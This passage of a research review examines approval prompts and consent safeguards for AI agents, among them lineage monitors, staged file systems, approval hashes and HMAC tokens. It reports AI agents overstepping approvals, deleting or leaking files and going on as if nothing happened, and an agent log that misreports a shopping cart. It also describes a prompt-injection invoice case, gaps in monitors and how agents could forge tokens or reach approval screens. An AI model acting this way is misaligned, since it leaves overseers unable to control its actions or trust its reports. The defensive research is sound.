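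Some of the improvement probably came from Operator itself. When it ran unsupervised, it avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Those five tasks are the closest to an approval decision, and overseers did worst on them. The table shows how often participants avoided each manipulation.

| Manipulation | Working alone | Overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Confusingly worded question | 45.5% | 81.8% |
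| Harmful option selected in advance | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Forced communication or disclosure | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Disguised information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Registration that only seems compulsory | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Each percentage is based on only about 11 people, so the exact values are unreliable. Participants also often avoided a manipulation by ending the task when Operator did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. This counted as a success in the study, but in real use it would also leave the task unfinished.

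Watching the agent Operator narrowed people's attention. Participants said they had not noticed a manipulation in 66% of the tasks they oversaw and 59% of those they did themselves. One explained, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Eight participants described switching between Operator's written plan and its actions on the screen, often missing actions because the display changed quickly. Thirteen had to guess why Operator had made a choice.

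Tang and colleagues recommend that confirmations show what the agent inspected, which options it considered and which manipulative features it noticed or missed. They suggest marking these on the page itself so that people don't have to split their attention between two panels. The harness can record which pages an agent opened, but it can't confirm that the model considered a particular clause, so the display would still rely on the agent's own account for that.

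A prompt can do more with the form that the agent is about to submit. The browser card by Irshad and colleagues already takes the main values from there. To catch options that a site selected in advance, a card would have to list every choice in the form and identify who made it, as in this invented example:

```
Submit this form to videos.example?

Plan                           Basic, £6.99 a month   Chosen by the agent
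Share data with advertisers    YES                    ! Already selected by the site
Renew automatically            YES                    ! Already selected by the site
```

This would have shown the ticked box that the two models left ticked. It would not reveal a condition hidden in the terms of service, and a form with sixty fields would produce a very long card. The renderer also uses the site's own labels, so a confusingly worded question would be just as confusing in the prompt.

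Participants in the study were happy to let an agent fill in their details, but several wanted to choose the product themselves. One suggested that the agent present its top three options. Choosing from a short list takes longer than approving a click, but the list shows people alternatives they would otherwise miss.

Some programs have no form that the renderer can read. For example, an agent working through a remote desktop may receive only an image of the screen, so the renderer can show little else. If the service also offers a tool with named arguments, the harness can require the agent to use that tool for consequential actions. Someone reviewing an email would then see the recipient and attachment instead of only the position of the "Send" button.

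## Showing consequences and earlier steps

An action can break the user's instructions even though every field in its approval prompt is acceptable. In the invoice case that Hossain and colleagues use as their main example, the agent has to reconcile supplier invoices and may give the external auditor only the summary totals. The vendor's note misleads the agent into filling report.csv with individual invoice rows and requesting approval to send it to the auditor. The user has allowed the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary. Even if a trusted renderer displayed all of this correctly, the reviewer would see no reason to refuse.

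Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request to something the agent did earlier. A local violation is visible in the tool call itself, as in the Keller email, where the second address is on the CC line.

Before the prompt appears, Hossain and colleagues' Cumulative Consent Ledger selects the earlier steps that matter for this email. If the prompt instead listed everything the agent has done so far, the reviewer would have to pick out those steps from perhaps thirty.

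### Recording where a file came from

The ledger relies on a recorder outside the model's control. For each step, the recorder saves the operation, its actual arguments, the files and other resources involved, the effects it observed, and references to where the data came from. It does not use the agent's account of the step.

A program called the monitor turns these records into a lineage graph, which shows how files and messages depend on one another. A link can mean that one item derives from another, or that the agent copied an item somewhere or gave someone access to it.

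When the agent writes a new file *z′* after reading the inputs *z*₁ to *z*ₖ, the new file inherits the ancestry of them all:

*L*(*z′*) ⊇ *L*(*z*₁) ∪ *L*(*z*₂) ∪ … ∪ *L*(*z*ₖ)

Here *L*(*z*) is the set of sources that *z* may draw on, and ⊇ means the new file's set contains at least everything on the right. If the agent reads the raw invoices and a table of exchange rates before writing report.csv, the ledger lists both as ancestors, even if the agent used only one. The rule can include false ancestors to avoid silently dropping a sensitive one.

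Before a consequential action, the monitor works out the combined effect of the action and the steps behind it, and returns one of three verdicts:

- **Unknown:** the lineage records for this action are incomplete.
- **Violation:** the records are complete, and the effect breaks the user's restriction.
- **Allowed:** the records are complete, and the effect doesn't break the restriction.

The monitor first checks that the records are complete, so a gap can't lead to a verdict of "allowed". If the agent built the file with a program the recorder couldn't observe, the verdict is "unknown".

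In the invoice case, a file's ancestry alone doesn't show whether the file is allowed, because a file of totals derives from the same raw rows as a forbidden copy of them. The monitor also has to detect whether the agent added up the amounts or copied the rows. Hossain and colleagues do say that it compares the "summary totals only" restriction with how the file was derived. This comparison is presumably easier when a spreadsheet function adds up the amounts than when the model reads the rows and writes the new file itself.

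### The cost of inheriting everything

Lineage tracking comes from information-flow control, a branch of computer security in which software labels data and tracks the labels as the data moves. Its best-known difficulty is label creep. As *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) defines it, every operation that uses sensitive information produces output that is also marked sensitive. After an agent reads a salary file, everything it writes that day could be labeled confidential, even unrelated messages such as a lunch invitation.

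*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case "label explosion", where every piece of data carries every label. A reviewer would then see the same warning on every email and learn nothing from it. The "uninspectable" label that Weng's analyser put on most ordinary commands was similarly uninformative.

One remedy for label creep is to divide the work among several agents, so that each reads less. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* reports that this reduces the spread of labels, but the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. Another remedy is to estimate which inputs contributed to an output and drop the labels from the rest. The method in *Sightline* (2026) removed 50.0% of the label creep for an agent based on the model Qwen3-8B, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. Reviewers would see fewer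 needless warnings, but occasionally a dangerous file would appear without one.

Data can also affect an action without appearing in it. Suppose an agent reads a confidential list of planned redundancies and then cancels training courses for the people on it. The cancellations contain none of the list's text, but they reveal who is on it. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) treats this kind of influence separately from copied content. Across 400 scenarios, its tool, NeuroTaint, detected flows with an F1 score of 0.928, compared with 0.522 for an earlier system. (F1 combines missed flows and false alarms, and 1 is perfect.) NeuroTaint analyses runs offline, so it suits a later audit better than a live approval prompt.

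Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested a cruder guard that doesn't track lineage. Once the agent has read data in a session, any call that could send data out requires approval unless every destination is on an approved list. The researchers replayed recorded agent runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The guard would have stopped all 29 for approval, compared with 18 under a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes. It added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs, because the read/write rule already required 1,895. All 11 extra catches depended on treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak. The guard doesn't show the reviewer which earlier step matters.

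### What the reviewer sees

Hossain and colleagues base the ledger's screen on four principles:

1. Restate the user's intent. The original restriction appears at the top in the user's exact words, so the reviewer doesn't have to rely on memory.
2. Bind the review to the exact action. The tool, file and recipient come from the recorder, and the system checks again if they change after the review.
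3. Compose the consequence. One statement gives the combined effect of the pending action and the earlier steps that matter.
4. Keep every claim checkable. Each consequence links to the events that support it, and missing evidence appears as missing.

A simplified screen for the invoice case might look like this:

```
Your instruction   "Send the auditor summary totals only."

Earlier steps      E03  Selected raw invoice rows      [Open]
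                   E04  Wrote them to report.csv       [Open]

Pending action     Send report.csv to the external auditor

Combined effect    The auditor would receive a file made from
                   raw invoice rows.

[ Refuse ]   [ Approve ]
```

The prompt shows the combined effect directly above the buttons. It describes the outcome without calling it a violation, so the reviewer has to compare the outcome with the instruction. A product could also show the monitor's verdict to spare the reviewer this comparison, but some reviewers would probably start following the verdict without reading the rest, as people often do when advice comes with an explanation.

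### The study of 960 decisions

Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger with 80 volunteers, each of whom saw one of four interfaces. After two practice rounds, each participant approved or refused 12 proposals, half of which broke the user's instructions. The scenarios involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, and had up to 12 earlier steps.

The conventional prompt had a short description of the action. The second interface added the exact arguments, and the third added the user's restriction and a complete log in time order. The last interface, the ledger, contained the same facts as the log but organised them around the consequence.

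| Interface | Unsafe proposals approved | Benign proposals approved | Median time | Comprehension score | Workload score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s | 57.1% | 27.3 |
| With exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s | 67.9% | 31.6 |
| With restriction and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s | 76.7% | 44.3 |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s | 81.7% | 43.0 |

Unsafe approvals were 30.8 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the conventional prompt, and 22.5 of those points came from adding information. The evidence that reorganising the facts also helps is much weaker. Participants approved 39 of 120 unsafe proposals with the log and 29 of 120 with the ledger. After adjusting for differences between participants and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate a reduction of 7.9 points. The 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points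 to an increase of 3.8, so reorganising the facts may have prevented many unsafe approvals or none.

Participants decided about 5.4 seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, though the interval (0.1 to 11.0) only just excludes zero. They found the two about equally demanding, and both far more demanding than the conventional prompt. Assembling the evidence seems to save people some of the work of connecting it, but they still have to read it.

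The ledger might also make reviewers refuse slightly more legitimate work than the log does, but the interval for the difference runs from 10.9 points fewer approvals with the ledger to 7.5 points more. This uncertainty matters because most real requests are legitimate. If 10 of every 1,000 proposals were unsafe and the study's rates still held, the ledger would stop about three more unsafe actions than the conventional prompt and block about 58 more legitimate ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm an unsafe action would do and how easily the agent can ask again.

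The rates may well not hold in practice. Half of the proposals in the study were unsafe, which gave participants good reason to stay alert. A reviewer who sees bad requests only once a month may stop looking for them. The participants were unpaid volunteers from social media communities, not people who approve payments or file transfers for a living. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analyses and describe them as exploratory.

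Participants approved fewer unsafe proposals with the ledger than with the log, both for cumulative violations (22 of 80 against 29 of 80) and for local ones (7 of 40 against 10 of 40). The gap was widest in 12-step workflows, at 13 of 60 against 20 of 60. But when a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe proposals with each interface.

A single sentence may be too short to explain such a chain. If an agent copies salary figures into a spreadsheet, charts them, and puts the chart in a slide deck, "This deck was made from salary figures" leaves out the steps that would make the claim believable. Hossain and colleagues suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation for these cases but haven't tested either. With only 30 decisions per interface, the lack of improvement could also be due to chance.

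### How well the monitor finds violations

Participants always saw a correct statement of the consequence. In real use, the monitor has to find the consequence first, and if it misses one, the reviewer sees a request that looks harmless. Hossain and colleagues therefore tested the monitor separately, without human reviewers, on 120 scripted proposals that broke the user's restriction and 120 matching harmless ones.

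The monitor detected 107 of the 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It raised five false alarms on the harmless proposals and returned "unknown" for two. It found 95.0% of local violations but 86.2% of cumulative ones, the kind it was built to reveal. The scripts were variations on 24 pairs of scenarios, and real work would be more varied.

Removing the lineage links from the monitor cut its detection of cumulative violations from 86.2% to 60.0%, and removing all memory of earlier steps cut it to 20.0%. Without access to the user's restriction, the monitor detected only 37.5%, and false alarms rose from 5 to 15 of the 120 harmless proposals. General warnings about sensitive data are evidently a poor substitute for the user's own instruction. Detection also fell to 63.8% when the recorder captured only part of the agent's activity. Such gaps are likely in an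 office where the agent uses several outside services.

The harness can also use the verdicts to block actions without asking anyone. With blocking on, two agents carried out unauthorised actions in 6 and 7 of 120 attack runs, down from 52 and 58. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 harmless runs. Both agents used small models with about 8 billion parameters, so the figures may differ for the larger models in commercial products.

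Blocking every "unknown" prevents many more harmless runs from finishing when records are incomplete. In that test, the agent completed only 76.7% of them. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending these cases to a person instead, with a statement of what is missing. The gate would then handle the clear violations, and the reviewer would spend time on cases that need judgment. But the reviewer can't recover a missing record through judgment alone, so the prompt should offer something to inspect, such as the file itself.

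### Previews and diffs

A preview shows the reviewer the result of an action before it takes effect. For report.csv, the prompt could show the number of rows and the first few lines. If those lines contained supplier names and invoice numbers, the officer would know that the file held more than totals, which its ancestry alone would not show. But the first few lines might be totals, with the raw rows starting on line 40, and the preview would then miss them.

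The usual preview for a text edit is a diff, which lists the lines the edit removes and adds. A diff is especially useful when the command is harder to read than its effect. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asked Codex to replace one word in a file. Codex requested approval for a shell script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result, whereas a diff would have shown one changed line.

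Diffs are less helpful for large changes. An agent that reformats a project may alter 4,000 lines, and a harmful change is easy to miss among them. Grouping the changes helps, for instance by listing deleted files and altered access settings before ordinary text edits. Diffs also represent some actions poorly. For a change to a shared folder's permissions, the reviewer needs a list of the people who would gain access, which the harness would have to look up.

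These previews are possible only when software can work out the result in advance, which it often can't do for a script. The alternative is to run the script somewhere its changes don't take effect yet, then show the reviewer what it did.

### Letting the agent work on staged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents mishandling files. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 identify a weakness without showing harm. People are more likely to post about a wiped drive than a small mistake, so the collection shows how agents mishandle files but not how often.

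The agent overwrote or otherwise wrongly changed files in 44% of the harm and attack reports, deleted files in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. About 42% of the reports involved files outside the project. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases. Where the recovery outcome was known, 40% of cases involved permanent loss and another 29% took substantial effort to repair.

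User review contributed to the failures in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of those, the user had chosen to let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt was uninformative, usually because it showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports belong to both groups. The harness contributed to the failures in 218 reports and the model in 168, so better prompts alone would leave many of these failures in place.

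One proposed remedy is YoloFS, a layer between the agent and the computer's normal file system. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately. The agent sees its changes, but the user's files stay as they were. The agent can't commit the changes itself. At the end, the user reviews a list of everything the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed, then commits or discards the changes.

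YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what changed, so the agent can notice a mistake and go back. Restoring a snapshot cannot undo the disclosure of a secret, so YoloFS requires approval before the agent opens a file in a protected location. If an agent builds a program with a malicious component that tries to read the user's private login key, an ordinary prompt would show only the build command. The YoloFS prompt would request permission for the build to read the key, which is much easier to judge.

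Zhong and colleagues gave Claude Code 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it saw the changes and accepted them. For example, the agent considered it normal for a deployment script to copy the source code elsewhere and then delete the original folder.

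The user could still have discarded those changes, because YoloFS had only staged them. But a program answered the prompts in these experiments, so the results don't show whether a person would have objected. The three cases are also hard for a reviewer to judge, since the damage looks like part of the job.

On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code averaged 0.4 user decisions per task with YoloFS and 0.9 without it, and succeeded about equally often (99% and 98%). Codex averaged 0.4 without YoloFS and completed every task. These counts exclude the final review, where staging puts much of the user's work. Seventeen developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) mostly gave agents small tasks, which made the work easier to review afterwards. An agent that works all night could leave several hundred staged changes, and the user might commit them all without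 reading the list.

YoloFS covers only files, while *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also stages outgoing actions. It keeps local changes in a temporary copy and holds emails, chat messages and requests to other services in an outbox. When the task is ready, it checks the staged changes, the outbox and the lineage together, then either releases everything or discards the changes and sends nothing.

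In one example, an agent investigating a service failure reads logs that contain a secret access key. It summarises the logs and drafts a message to the support team's channel. Each step is reasonable, but the summary may pass on the secret. A scanner that looks for the exact key could miss it if the agent has reworded or encoded it, but the lineage still connects the message to the logs.

Chen and colleagues report that Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in their tests before any harm took effect, while versions of existing defences stopped 14. They designed the workflows and built those versions themselves, so independent tests could give a less favourable result. An outbox also delays work. If the agent needs Maria Keller's reply to finish its task, someone has to approve the email before the agent can prepare the rest of the task for review.

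### What undo can restore

An undo button can make an approval seem less important, sometimes rightly. If a person can fully reverse a file edit, for example, an agent may not need to ask before making it. Waghmare and Sufi propose five classes of action, based on what a person could do afterwards.

| Class | What is possible afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | There is nothing to reverse | Reading a calendar |
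| Restorable | The user can put back the exact earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy |
| Compensable | A further step gives an acceptable result at a known cost | Booking a room with a fixed cancellation fee |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Changing who controls an account |
| Irreversible | Nothing can recall the effect or make up for it | Emailing a spreadsheet to another company |

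An action is restorable only if someone has recorded the earlier state in full, the user or agent can put it back without needing anyone else, and no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. The Keller email fails the last condition as soon as Lindqvist opens it, even if the officer later deletes the message from the server. *Parallax* (2026) proposes automatic snapshots for agents but makes the same exception for sent emails and outside services. It recommends requiring a person's approval before such irreversible actions.

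Restoring an old version of a file can also erase later changes. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, added a later change by someone else, and then restored the saved copy, which erased the later change every time. Merging the versions removed only the agent's edit when the two changes were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the software left the file unchanged for a person to resolve. These were small synthetic tests, but the same problem occurs when people share documents.

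The same operation can be reversible in one program and not in another. After closing a browser tab that held an unsaved draft in a plain text box, the researchers recovered the draft in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. When the draft was in a rich text editor, they couldn't recover it in any of the three browsers.

Even specialists may disagree about whether an action is reversible. One of the researchers reviewed classifications for 148 tools with an AI's help and agreed with the project's draft on only 75. Most of the differences were toward greater caution. Some came from different assumptions, for example about who could carry out the recovery.

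A prompt should therefore state the conditions for undoing an action instead of just promising that the user can undo it. For the file, it could say, "You can restore today's version of this file, but doing so will also remove any later edits." This is longer than "Undo available", but the officer can act on it. For the email, the prompt could say, "You cannot take this back once it is sent."

### Faster checking and misplaced confidence

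A well-organised record can make people feel that they have checked an agent's work more thoroughly than they have. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and runs code, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the second and third, participants judged finished answers rather than approving actions, but they also had to find a mistake in a record of earlier steps.

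The first study used the agent's normal display, which lists its plan, each action, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Participants also found the display long and repetitive.

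The second study compared three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's actions in sequence, a text had statements linked to screenshots, and a checklist showed whether the answer met each requirement and which assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognized the agent's wrong answers 39.1% of the time with the flowchart, 52.2% with the linked text and 65.2% with the checklist. The checklist took the longest to use. These comparisons are rough because each display was used with different tasks.

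People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. A prompt that lists earlier steps can mislead reviewers in the same way. In the invoice case, reading invoices, making a file and sending it to the auditor can look reasonable because that is roughly what the user asked for. The list needs to draw attention to the step that conflicts with the instruction.

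In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared the normal display with a new one that linked the checklist to the agent's full record. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the normal one, though the interval for this difference includes zero. Overall accuracy was 77.1% with the new display and 72.9% with the normal one, a difference of two judgments out of 48.

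Even that small gain didn't come from finding more errors. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display. When they accepted a wrong answer, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the normal one. This difference is also uncertain, because its interval only just excludes zero.

The ledger study was more encouraging, because participants' confidence matched their accuracy somewhat better with the ledger than with the log. The results may differ because the ledger's statements came from trusted records and were correct, whereas the checklist repeated the agent's claims, including the false ones. This explanation is tentative, since the two studies also used different tasks and had few participants.

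### When the summary is wrong

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared the checklists by hand from the agent's record. If the record wrongly listed a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick, so participants sometimes saw false assurances in a form that was easy to scan. One participant said a tick made the system seem "100% confident". The researchers suspect that the ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence, but they didn't test the same display without the ticks.

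A similar error occurred in the first study, when a participant used the agent to order food. The agent's log listed three items in the shopping cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two. The browser view would have revealed the mistake.

Hossain and colleagues call for a study that gives reviewers deliberately wrong or incomplete summaries of consequences and measures how many they catch. Nobody appears to have run one yet. The effects probably depend on the kind of error. If the monitor misses a link, the prompt might describe report.csv as a file made from an approved summary table. The officer would then have little reason to open the supporting events, and might find the explanation more reassuring than a bare file name. If the monitor adds a false ancestor, the officer may refuse a harmless file or, after several such warnings, learn to ignore them.

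The monitor can also misread the instruction even when its records are perfect. "Summary totals only" might allow one total for each supplier or just one for the whole quarter. Quoting the instruction in full helps because the officer knows what they meant and can notice if the software has interpreted it differently.

Links to the evidence help only if people follow them. In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, some participants didn't look at all the screenshots behind a claim, and some believed they had checked thoroughly when they had missed relevant information. A designer can reduce this problem by putting the decisive evidence beside the claim, so the reviewer doesn't have to open anything. A precise statement such as "2 of the 9 steps behind this file were not recorded" is safer than a tick because it shows the reviewer where the check stopped.

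A preview of the file is another safeguard because software can generate it without the lineage records. A missing record could make the summary wrong but wouldn't change the rows in the file. If the prompt described report.csv as containing only totals and the preview beside it showed individual invoice numbers, the officer could see the contradiction before approving the email.

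## Making sure the approved action is the one that runs

An accurate prompt protects the finance officer only if the action stays the same until it runs and nobody else can answer the prompt. Suppose the officer refused the Keller email because it copied Lindqvist, and the agent proposed it again with Maria Keller as the only recipient. The officer reads the new card carefully and presses "Send". If the address changes before the email is sent, a stranger receives the spreadsheet even though the card was correct.

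Such a change can happen without an attacker. The agent might revise a request that is still waiting for approval, or another program might update the record the request relies on. The officer's careful review also doesn't help if the agent can press "Send" itself or cover the card with a harmless-looking window.

### Binding an approval to one exact action

A harness can detect later changes by tying the approval to a hash of the action. In Weng's design, the hash covers the action's canonical form. For the email, the harness would take four steps:

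1. Put the proposed call in canonical form and build the card from it.
2. Compute the hash when the officer approves, and store it with the approval.
3. Compute the hash again just before sending, from the call it is about to execute.
4. Send the email if the two hashes match, and otherwise refuse or ask again.

If *A* is the approved action, *A′* is the one about to run and *H* is the hash function, *A′* may run only if:

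*H*(Canon(*A′*)) = *H*(Canon(*A*))

Here is the check on an email whose recipient has changed (the hashes are invented and shortened):

```
             Approved                    About to run
To           m.keller@auditor.example    m.keller@auditors.example
Cc           none                        none
Attachment   q3_expenses.xlsx            q3_expenses.xlsx
Hash         4f9c...e21a                 b07a...93d5
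```

One extra letter in the address produces a different hash, so the harness stops the email. The harness can't tell from the hashes alone what changed. If it also keeps the approved values, it can show the officer both addresses with the message "The recipient has changed since you approved this email", so the officer has one line to check instead of a whole card.

The canonical form prevents needless prompts over trivial differences, such as field order. Irshad and colleagues go further and compare only a few critical values, chiefly the recipient and the amount, ignoring spaces and capital letters. Their browser checks these values in the outgoing request, because a web page can rewrite a form after the user clicks "Approve". Checking only a few values interrupts the user less often, but it could miss a changed attachment or message.

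The harness can add a hash of each attachment's contents to the canonical form. This detects changes to the file that a snapshot recording only its name would miss. However, if a colleague corrects a figure in the spreadsheet after the approval, the officer has to approve the email again. The harness could instead save a copy of the file at approval and send that, but then Maria Keller would receive the uncorrected figure.

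Comparing hashes also doesn't show whether an approval has already been used. If the officer approves a £4,200 payment and the agent submits it twice, both requests match. Wang describes a design by Kumar in which the approval record also notes whether the approval has been used. Kumar examined two ways to handle changes to a waiting request. The software can check the whole operation again before running it, or it can prevent anyone except the approver from editing the request.

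Weng's prototype refused all three substituted actions in its tests. Weng treats this as a demonstration that the check works as designed.

Binding an approval to a proposal also doesn't ensure that the proposal is correct. *Janus* (2026) describes a system that ties each approval to its proposal and keeps a signed log, which an auditor can later verify offline. In tests with loan requests, the system refused every loan that the model declared to be over its limit. But it paid several loans for which the model had understated the request, because it doesn't compare the model's declaration with the original document.

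### Keeping the agent away from the approval screen

Matching hashes prove nothing about who pressed the button. Consent integrity therefore also requires a trusted path between the person and the harness.

Weng considers this path weakest in a terminal on a shared machine. The agent's text and the approval prompt appear in the same window, so the text can imitate the prompt. A stronger design displays the prompt in a part of the program that the agent's content can't reach. Irshad and colleagues draw their card in the browser's own interface, outside the web page, so the page can't restyle the card, push details out of view or add text to it.

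This separation protects the card from a hostile page but may not protect it from an agent that controls the whole desktop, because the agent could click the browser's own buttons. The harness would also have to stop the agent's clicks and keystrokes from reaching the card. Irshad and colleagues assume that the page can't alter the browser's interface and that the computer is trustworthy.

Approving actions on a separate device gives the strongest separation from the agent. Kodathala and colleagues send the approval card to the user's phone, which an agent on the office computer normally can't operate. The officer has to pick up the phone, unlock it, read the card and confirm. This is reasonable for a large payment but tiresome for twenty emails a day. Long messages are also harder to read on a phone, and work stops if the battery dies.

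The harness can reduce this burden by matching the procedure to the risk. Irshad and colleagues use a single-tap confirmation when the recipient and amount come from the user's own request. A designer could require the phone only for new payees, changes of account ownership and permanent deletion. Nobody appears to have measured how much time a separate device adds when people review agent actions.

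For some irreversible actions, such as deleting a single resource, Cloudscape recommends keeping the "Allow" button disabled until the user types a confirmation phrase. This should prevent a careless click, but it isn't a trusted path, since an agent with access to the keyboard could type the phrase too.

### Wang's approval token

A hash of the email identifies what the officer approved, but it doesn't determine which agent may send it or for how long. In September 2026, Wang proposed an approval token that records these conditions as well. It has seven fields:

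| Field | What it records | In the Keller example |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | The person who gave the approval | The finance officer |
| Agent | The agent that may use it | The main agent |
| Session | The conversation in which the approval applies | Today's chat |
| Tool | The tool the agent may call | send_email |
| Arguments | A hash of the approved values | The recipient, subject, message and attachment |
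| Scope | The action or pattern of actions covered | This email only |
| Expiry | The time when the approval lapses | 5 p.m. today |

The token combines these fields using a secret key *k*:

token = HMAC*ₖ*(principal, agent, session, tool, SHA-256(arguments), scope, expiry)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and HMAC computes a hash with a secret key, so only someone with the key can produce a valid token. An issuer program creates the token and stores it without giving it to the agent. Before each call, a guard program finds the approved scope that covers the call and recomputes the token from the call's details. It then looks for a matching stored token that hasn't expired or been revoked. If it finds none, it denies the call.

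For a standing approval, the arguments field contains a hash of the approved pattern, because nobody knows the future arguments when the user gives permission. If the officer has allowed all emails to one company, an email to anyone there matches. The token still restricts who can use the permission and when, but it only checks that the arguments fit the pattern.

The protection depends on keeping the key from the agent. In Wang's design, only the issuer and the guard hold it. But the pilot stored the key in a file that the agent's own user account could read, so an agent that found the file could forge tokens. For production use, Wang recommends isolating the key from the agent, for example with a separate service account or hardware protection. The paper doesn't test whether an agent could steal the key.

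### Replaying 118 runs with the token

Wang found that Claude Code often carried out actions beyond what an approval was meant to cover, without asking again. The paper is a working draft, and Wang tested one version of the product in specially constructed environments, so the results can't show how common the problem is in ordinary use.

To evaluate the token, Wang ran the recorded tool calls from 118 runs through the guard with and without the token. In 18 runs, a subagent had used an approval given to the main agent, and the token blocked all of them. It also blocked all 20 runs in which an approval had carried over from another session. The second result is weaker because Claude Code's standing rules don't record a session. Wang had to make up an identifier for the earlier session, so the test shows that the guard rejects a mismatch, but not that it handles a real approval across two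 sessions.

The token almost never helped when an approved command did more than its text stated, leaving 28 of 29 such runs unchanged. In the exception, the model had added a second command to the approved one, so the text no longer matched. In the other runs, the text stayed within what the user had approved, and a script in the project caused the extra effect, as with the snapshot that included an edit to a notes file.

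Checking whether the project had changed since the approval wouldn't have helped either because, as Wang notes, the scripts were in place before anyone gave permission. The harness would have to examine the scripts before asking for approval, as Weng's analyser does, or hold the results back for review.

The token may also block legitimate work. In Wang's six live tests of the subagent and session cases, the guard denied the unauthorised call every time, but none of the sessions finished its task. Wang attributes this partly to the test design, since the main agent in the subagent cases was instructed not to run the command itself. It is still unknown whether the token would allow properly delegated work.

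In another live test, the guard's strict matching blocked five of the agent's six shell commands, even though those five only inspected the project. The guard allowed the sixth because it matched the approval exactly, but that command still saved the unmentioned edit.

### What a standing approval covers

These results depend on what the user is assumed to have agreed to. Wang assumes that an approval doesn't extend to subagents or later sessions unless the configuration allows it, but acknowledges that a user could authorise them in advance. A person who presses "Always allow" probably expects the approval to still apply tomorrow. Software can enforce either interpretation, but the prompt has to make clear whether the approval carries over to subagents and later sessions.

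Cloudscape defines three approval options. "Allow this time" covers one call, "Allow for this chat" covers later uses of the same tool or command in the current conversation, and "Always allow" covers them in all conversations. These definitions specify duration but not targets or subagents. If the officer chose "Always allow" for the Keller email, the agent could later send any file to anyone.

Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, use a similar email to argue that a tool's name is a poor guide to the risk of using it. A standing approval should therefore name its targets too. The officer's choices could look like this:

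| Choice | Wording in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Once | "Send this email once, exactly as shown. Any change will need your approval." |
| This session | "Until you close this chat, send files from /home/finance/reports to m.keller@auditor.example without asking. Reopening the chat will not restore this permission. Helper agents must ask separately." |
| Always | "In all chats until 31 December, send files from /home/finance/reports to m.keller@auditor.example without asking. Helper agents must ask separately. You can cancel this under Permissions." |

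The sentence about reopening is there because a session can last much longer than people expect. Michael and Roesner found that new sessions in Claude Cowork started without earlier permissions, but old sessions stayed in the app's history and kept their permissions when reopened. A user could unknowingly restore access to a folder by returning to an old conversation.

Under the two longer approvals, the agent can still write anything to Maria Keller without the officer reading it first. The prompt could add "You will not see these messages before they are sent". If sending unread messages is unacceptable, the harness should offer only "Once" for emails with new text.

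Li, Khabra and colleagues built a system called ConLeash that offers choices of this kind. It describes each call by four properties: where the data comes from, where it goes, how sensitive it is, and what the action does. A call runs without a prompt if all four fall within a permission the user has already given. For example, permission to send reports to Maria Keller would cover a fourth-quarter report from the same folder, but a payroll file or an email to Lindqvist would trigger a new prompt. Users can also write prohibitions that no later approval overrides, such as never sending files from outside a project to external recipients.

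On a benchmark of 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, ConLeash let 98.3% of benign calls through without a prompt and caught 99.4% of calls that exceeded the user's permission. The same researchers built both the system and the benchmark. On 50 real agent sessions, ConLeash detected 278 of 291 calls (95.5%) that went beyond the permitted limits.

In a study with 16 people, participants chose ConLeash's narrower standing approvals 3.5 times as often as they chose approvals for whole tools in the comparison system, and 15 of them preferred ConLeash. People seem willing to use narrower approvals when a prompt offers them, but more standing approvals also mean more actions that nobody reviews.

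*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, recommends that permission limits stay in place when an agent changes its plan. It also recommends separating what an agent is allowed to do from what the user asked it to do. The officer may have allowed emails to Maria Keller in general without wanting one sent today.

### How many prompts narrower approvals add

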